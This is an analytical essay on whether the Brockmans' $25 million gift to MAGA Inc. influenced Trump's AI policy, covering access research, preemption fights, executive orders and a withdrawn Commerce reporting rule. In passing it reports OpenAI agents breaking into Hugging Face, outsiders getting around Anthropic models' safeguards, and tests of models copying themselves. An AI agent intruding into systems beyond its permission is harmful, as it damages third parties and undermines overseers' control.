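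The public does not know when the Brockmans decided to give, so the date of the September dinner does not show whether the donation led to the invitation. If they had promised the money beforehand, the invitation could have been a thank-you. Or the dinner may have encouraged them to donate. The White House may also have invited them simply because of Greg's position at OpenAI, as it invited many other executives.

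Their reported dinner with Trump and Sergey Brin at Mar-a-Lago in October 2026 is better evidence of personal access, because it was private. Other donors have had similar dinners. The Badger Project's *Hendricks gave $25M to MAGA Inc., her largest recorded political donation ever* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Eric Schiermeyer gave MAGA Inc. $1 million and then discussed cryptocurrency with Trump over a private dinner at the club. But the Brockmans' dinner came thirteen months after their gift, when Greg was running OpenAI day to day, and there is no public account of what they discussed. The donation probably helped them stay in Trump's favour, but its effect cannot be separated from that of Greg's job.

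### What systematic research finds

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (no relation to Greg Brockman) tested the effect of donations on access more carefully, in a field experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The requests were otherwise alike, so the difference must have come from that information.

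The experiment is good evidence that politicians give donors more access, even when the donors are ordinary constituents. It did not measure whether the meetings changed any policy. It also applies imperfectly to the Brockmans, because the donors in the experiment had little besides their donations to get them a meeting, while a president has many reasons to meet the people who run OpenAI.

Research on policy favours is more mixed. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In roughly three-quarters of them, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. Most of those studies concerned contributions under strict legal limits, though. A member of Congress also votes in public as one of hundreds, while a president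 can change an agency's policy with a phone call.

Veljko Fotak, Hye Seung Lee, William Megginson and colleagues studied decisions closer to these in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2025). During Trump's first term, companies could ask the administration to exempt particular products from its tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials approved about one in seven of the roughly 7,000 applications studied, all from publicly traded companies. The chance of approval rose to nearly one in five for companies that had given substantially more to Republicans and fell to about one in ten for those that had given more to Democrats.

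This study includes the companies that asked and got nothing, which the journalists' lists do not, and it concerns the same president. Companies that give to Republicans may differ from other companies in ways the researchers could not fully control for, but size or lobbying skill alone does not easily explain why Democratic giving had the opposite effect. The study makes it more believable that a Trump administration would favour its donors. Even so, most companies with Republican ties had their requests refused. A tariff exemption also benefits one applicant, while a lighter AI policy helps OpenAI's competitors whether or not they gave, so a single AI executive has less reason to pay for it alone.

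### The boycott and criticism from a rival

The gift also lost OpenAI some customers' goodwill. QuitGPT, the boycott campaign under way when Brockman defended his donations in February 2026, asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers cited the $25 million gift and ICE's use of a hiring tool built on an OpenAI model. By June the campaign said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

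That number is the campaign's own count of pledges, and some people who pledged may not have cancelled their subscriptions. Many people also joined after OpenAI agreed at the end of February to supply AI to the Pentagon, so the total does not show how many objected to the donation. The boycott does show that an executive's political gift can hurt his company even when he pays for it himself.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, referred to the donations in a memo to his staff that The Information published in March 2026. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and Greg Brockman had given a lot. He did not name MAGA Inc., but it is the only known recipient of Brockman's money that exists to support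 Trump. (OpenAI says that the company itself has given nothing to any super PAC.)

Amodei in effect made the critics' argument in reverse, claiming that Trump's officials punish companies whose leaders do not donate. He had access to private dealings with the administration that outside critics lack. But he also had a strong interest in blaming the dispute on money, since the Pentagon had just turned to his main competitor. Anthropic had itself given $20 million in February to a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes Leading the Future. Amodei's memo also gave other reasons for the administration's hostility, including Anthropic's support for regulation, and he apologised for its tone within days.

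## Federal AI policy before and after the gift

The dates of federal AI decisions can help test three explanations for the Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. If the gift changed policy, the administration's positions should have shifted after 12 September 2025, when the group received the money. If it rewarded positions Trump already held, those positions should be on record before that date. If it bought access or protection, overall policy might not have changed, and the evidence should appear in particular decisions, such as how officials treated OpenAI compared with its rivals.

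The test is imperfect because a donor can reward a president and also hope for help later, and a private promise made before September would make the order of events less clear.

### Policy before September 2025

Trump opposed AI regulation from the start of his second term. He revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office, according to Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026). Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

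In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill covering only the most advanced models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says large parts of the tech industry fought even this narrow bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption, proposing that AI companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

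In May 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

Three weeks later, the White House revived the idea in its AI Action Plan by telling federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. The Verge's *Trump is bringing back the AI law moratorium* called the plan a "zombie" version of the failed ban. Trump also publicly called for a single federal standard.

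All of this happened at least seven weeks before the gift. When Brockman donated, the president already wanted the preemption that OpenAI had requested, as one would expect if the gift was a reward.

### The December 2025 executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill. They failed in early December. On 11 December, 90 days after the gift, Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

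Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order's two main measures against state AI laws. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force of lawyers whose only job is to fight those laws. It also denies states whose AI laws count as "onerous" the federal broadband money that the programme does not spend on building networks.

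The order cannot repeal a state law. A president can tell federal lawyers to sue and can put conditions on grants where Congress allows it, but a state may keep enforcing its law until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves.

The order is the best evidence for the theory that the gift changed policy, because the administration did become more aggressive after September. The order added a government task force dedicated to suing states to the older idea of using federal money as pressure. However, Congress had just refused to act for the second time that year, which gave Trump an obvious reason to use his own powers. The gift may have made him more persistent in pursuing a goal he already had.

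The AI industry also sought influence through political groups other than MAGA Inc. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. These groups include Leading the Future, which campaigns for preemption, but not MAGA Inc. The total also includes money from Anthropic, which funds the other side of the preemption debate.

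### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already preempt conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no such authority.

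The administration has had more success with pressure than with law. On 12 February 2026 the White House opposed a Utah bill that would have required developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected whistleblowers. The Next Web (2026) reported that a state House committee had passed the bill unanimously, but it went no further. Colorado faced suits from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and in May it replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

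Other states carried on. Six months after the order, Fortune (2026) found them regulating AI more, while Congress had stalled. Three state laws matter most to companies like OpenAI:

- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
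- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The governor signed it in July 2026, seven months after Trump's order, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state had done, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they had circulated a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The later bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

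On 19 November, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would stay in force. The administration has sought nearly the opposite. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

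If the Brockmans gave the money to get preemption, they have so far gotten an executive order and some pressure on individual states, but no law. This outcome doesn't show what they hoped for in September 2025, since donors don't always get what they want.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

OpenAI's public position had changed by then. In its policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) backed state efforts to align around the California, New York and Illinois laws. It wanted Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones. It would accept preemption of state laws only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place", and only for laws that address the same safety risks.

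The administration did nearly the opposite, attacking state laws while there was no federal framework to replace them. The Utah bill it opposed had much in common with the California law that OpenAI praised a few months later.

The agenda may not be entirely sincere. OpenAI published it two days after the statement distancing itself from Leading the Future, when the company badly needed to look friendly to regulation. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) also contrasted OpenAI's support for matching state laws, a strategy OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", with Brockman's funding of a super PAC that wants to preempt state laws. Matching state laws that are acceptable to OpenAI might serve the company almost as well as preemption. In any case, the agenda came nine months after the gift, so the March 2025 request is a better guide to what OpenAI wanted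 when Brockman gave.

### The order Trump dropped, and the one he signed

In spring 2026 the administration began to favour more oversight of AI, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Officials drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that much of what the White House was considering had been in the Biden-era safeguards that Trump undid.

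Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May but called off the signing while executives were travelling to Washington for the ceremony. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump to object. Sacks reportedly feared that the voluntary tests would become a licensing system in practice. Lawfare noted that even a voluntary scheme puts the companies that take part at a disadvantage, because they release their models later than those that don't.

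OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated support for the order. Musk, who had given MAGA Inc. $5 million, and Sacks, who had influence with Trump, opposed it and prevailed, at least for the moment. OpenAI was on the losing side even though its president and his wife had given $25 million. This counts against any theory that the size of the gift determined the policy, though it's unclear how much OpenAI or Brockman personally cared about the outcome.

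Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported that by mid-June Trump had signed another order, which created a voluntary framework for government review of some advanced models. The administration was also intervening company by company, without clear rules. The Next Web (2026), citing Politico, reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden official, called the result "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" and far more damaging to the companies than anything Biden had planned. Khan had an interest in a comparison that favoured his old employer, but the clearest change in federal AI policy after the gift was still towards more control, the opposite of what would be expected if the gift had bought deregulation.

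### Signs of protection

Ad hoc control gives officials more room to favour one company over another, so the access-or-protection theory deserves more attention here. According to Kahn, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos in May but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. In June the administration forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline after outsiders found a way around their safeguards. Techdirt reported that White House officials had told Axios it did not help that Anthropic brought in a security expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat".

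The protection theory predicts decisions like these, and they fit Dario Amodei's complaint that his company suffered for not donating. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Mythos was the first model with such abilities, so officials had reason to treat it differently regardless of donations. A better test would be to look at a company that had neither donated nor quarrelled with the government, but no one seems to have done this.

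Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues that AI investors who backed Trump wanted access all along. He points to a 2024 podcast in which Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, complained at length that Biden would not meet them. The podcast is decent evidence about those two men, but Brockman has made no similar complaint in the available reports.

In autumn 2026 Brockman got a public role in Trump's AI policy when he and five other technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement that the president had proposed, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese summary of a 21 October Reuters report. They promised to work with independent auditors and to ensure that their AI tools do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. OpenAI had particular reason to sign, since its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

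The critics who called Brockman inconsistent for signing the agreement were referring to his gift to Leading the Future, not the one to MAGA Inc. The agreement is weak evidence about the MAGA Inc. gift because five other executives also signed it, and it imposed extra commitments on OpenAI rather than giving the company a visible benefit. OpenAI has said that voluntary promises are not enough and that the country needs binding national rules.

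### The AI reporting rule

In September 2026, the investigative news site The Lever made the most direct attempt to connect the MAGA Inc. gift to a decision. Its reporter Freddy Brewster wrote that the administration had "formally withdrawn" a proposed AI rule after a series of donations from the industry. The withdrawal came less than three months after the Brockmans gave, according to Raw Story's summary, *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026).

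The Commerce Department proposed the rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. Companies developing the most powerful AI models, or owning very large computing clusters, would have had to report every quarter on what they were training and planned to train over the next six months, how they protected their models from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The reports would have covered tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or could copy itself. The department would have kept the reports confidential, and it could not have used the rule to stop a company from releasing a model.

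The Lever explains the rule's purpose by quoting official warnings about "dangerous accidents" and possible "injury or even loss of life". Those phrases come from a passage about military and other defence products that contain AI, so they make the rule sound more like a general safety law than it was. But the government also wanted the information to guard against misuse by hostile states and terrorists, and the rule would have been a real safeguard against that.

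The table shows the rule's history alongside the gifts to MAGA Inc. that Rashid (2026) lists in *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, a summary of The Lever's report.

| Date | The rule | Gifts to MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Commerce proposes it | |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the Biden order behind it | $5 million from Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Sam Altman |
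| February 2025 | | $1 million from Andreessen and Horowitz |
| March 2025 | | $5 million from Andreessen and Horowitz |
| June 2025 | | $5 million from Musk |
| September 2025 | | $25 million from the Brockmans |
| December 2025 | Commerce formally withdraws it | |

(Raw Story puts the March gifts at $9 million. Rashid's figure fits better with the $2.5 million payment from Andreessen in MAGA Inc.'s own report.)

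The January entry weakens The Lever's case against the Brockmans the most. Commerce had proposed the rule because Biden's order required it to collect this information, and Trump revoked that order almost eight months before the couple gave. The department could have continued under the Defense Production Act, the older law that supplied its legal power, but there was no reason to expect this administration to do so. Companies never had to comply with the rule, so withdrawing it in December did not relieve them of any existing obligation.

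The $5 million gift from Tools for Humanity came nine days before Trump repealed Biden's order, by Rashid's count. That timing is more suggestive, but Trump would almost certainly have repealed the order without the gift, since Republicans had promised to do so in their July 2024 platform.

The December date is also less informative than it looks. It comes from the Unified Agenda, the government's periodic list of rules in progress. Agencies record withdrawn proposals there as "completed" actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*. The Lever used the autumn 2025 edition, which seems to have appeared only in July 2026, when ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB releases its Fall 2025 Unified Agenda of Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) reported on one agency's part of it. This delay would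 explain why the withdrawal went unnoticed for so long.

The Lever appears to have the order of events right. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, a federal list of deregulatory actions completed by 30 September 2025, includes another abandoned proposal, on salmonella in poultry, but not the AI rule. The rule was therefore probably still formally pending when MAGA Inc. received the Brockmans' money. Officials may have decided in December to drop it, or they may just have been removing inactive entries for the new edition.

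Industry lobbying, which The Lever also reports, is another possible cause. Companies including OpenAI objected to the reporting requirement, and AI investors gave millions to Trump's campaign before the 2024 election. These efforts could have helped turn Trump against Biden's AI policy. If so, they may well have contributed to the rule's end, but the Brockmans gave their $25 million too late to have played a part.

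The gift could still have played a smaller role. Someone may have asked Commerce to withdraw the rule in the autumn, and the gift may have made officials more willing to do it. The Lever's report, as Rashid and Raw Story describe it, mentions no such request and does not identify who ordered the withdrawal. Spending $25 million to secure the withdrawal would also have been a poor use of the money, because the rule had been stalled since January.
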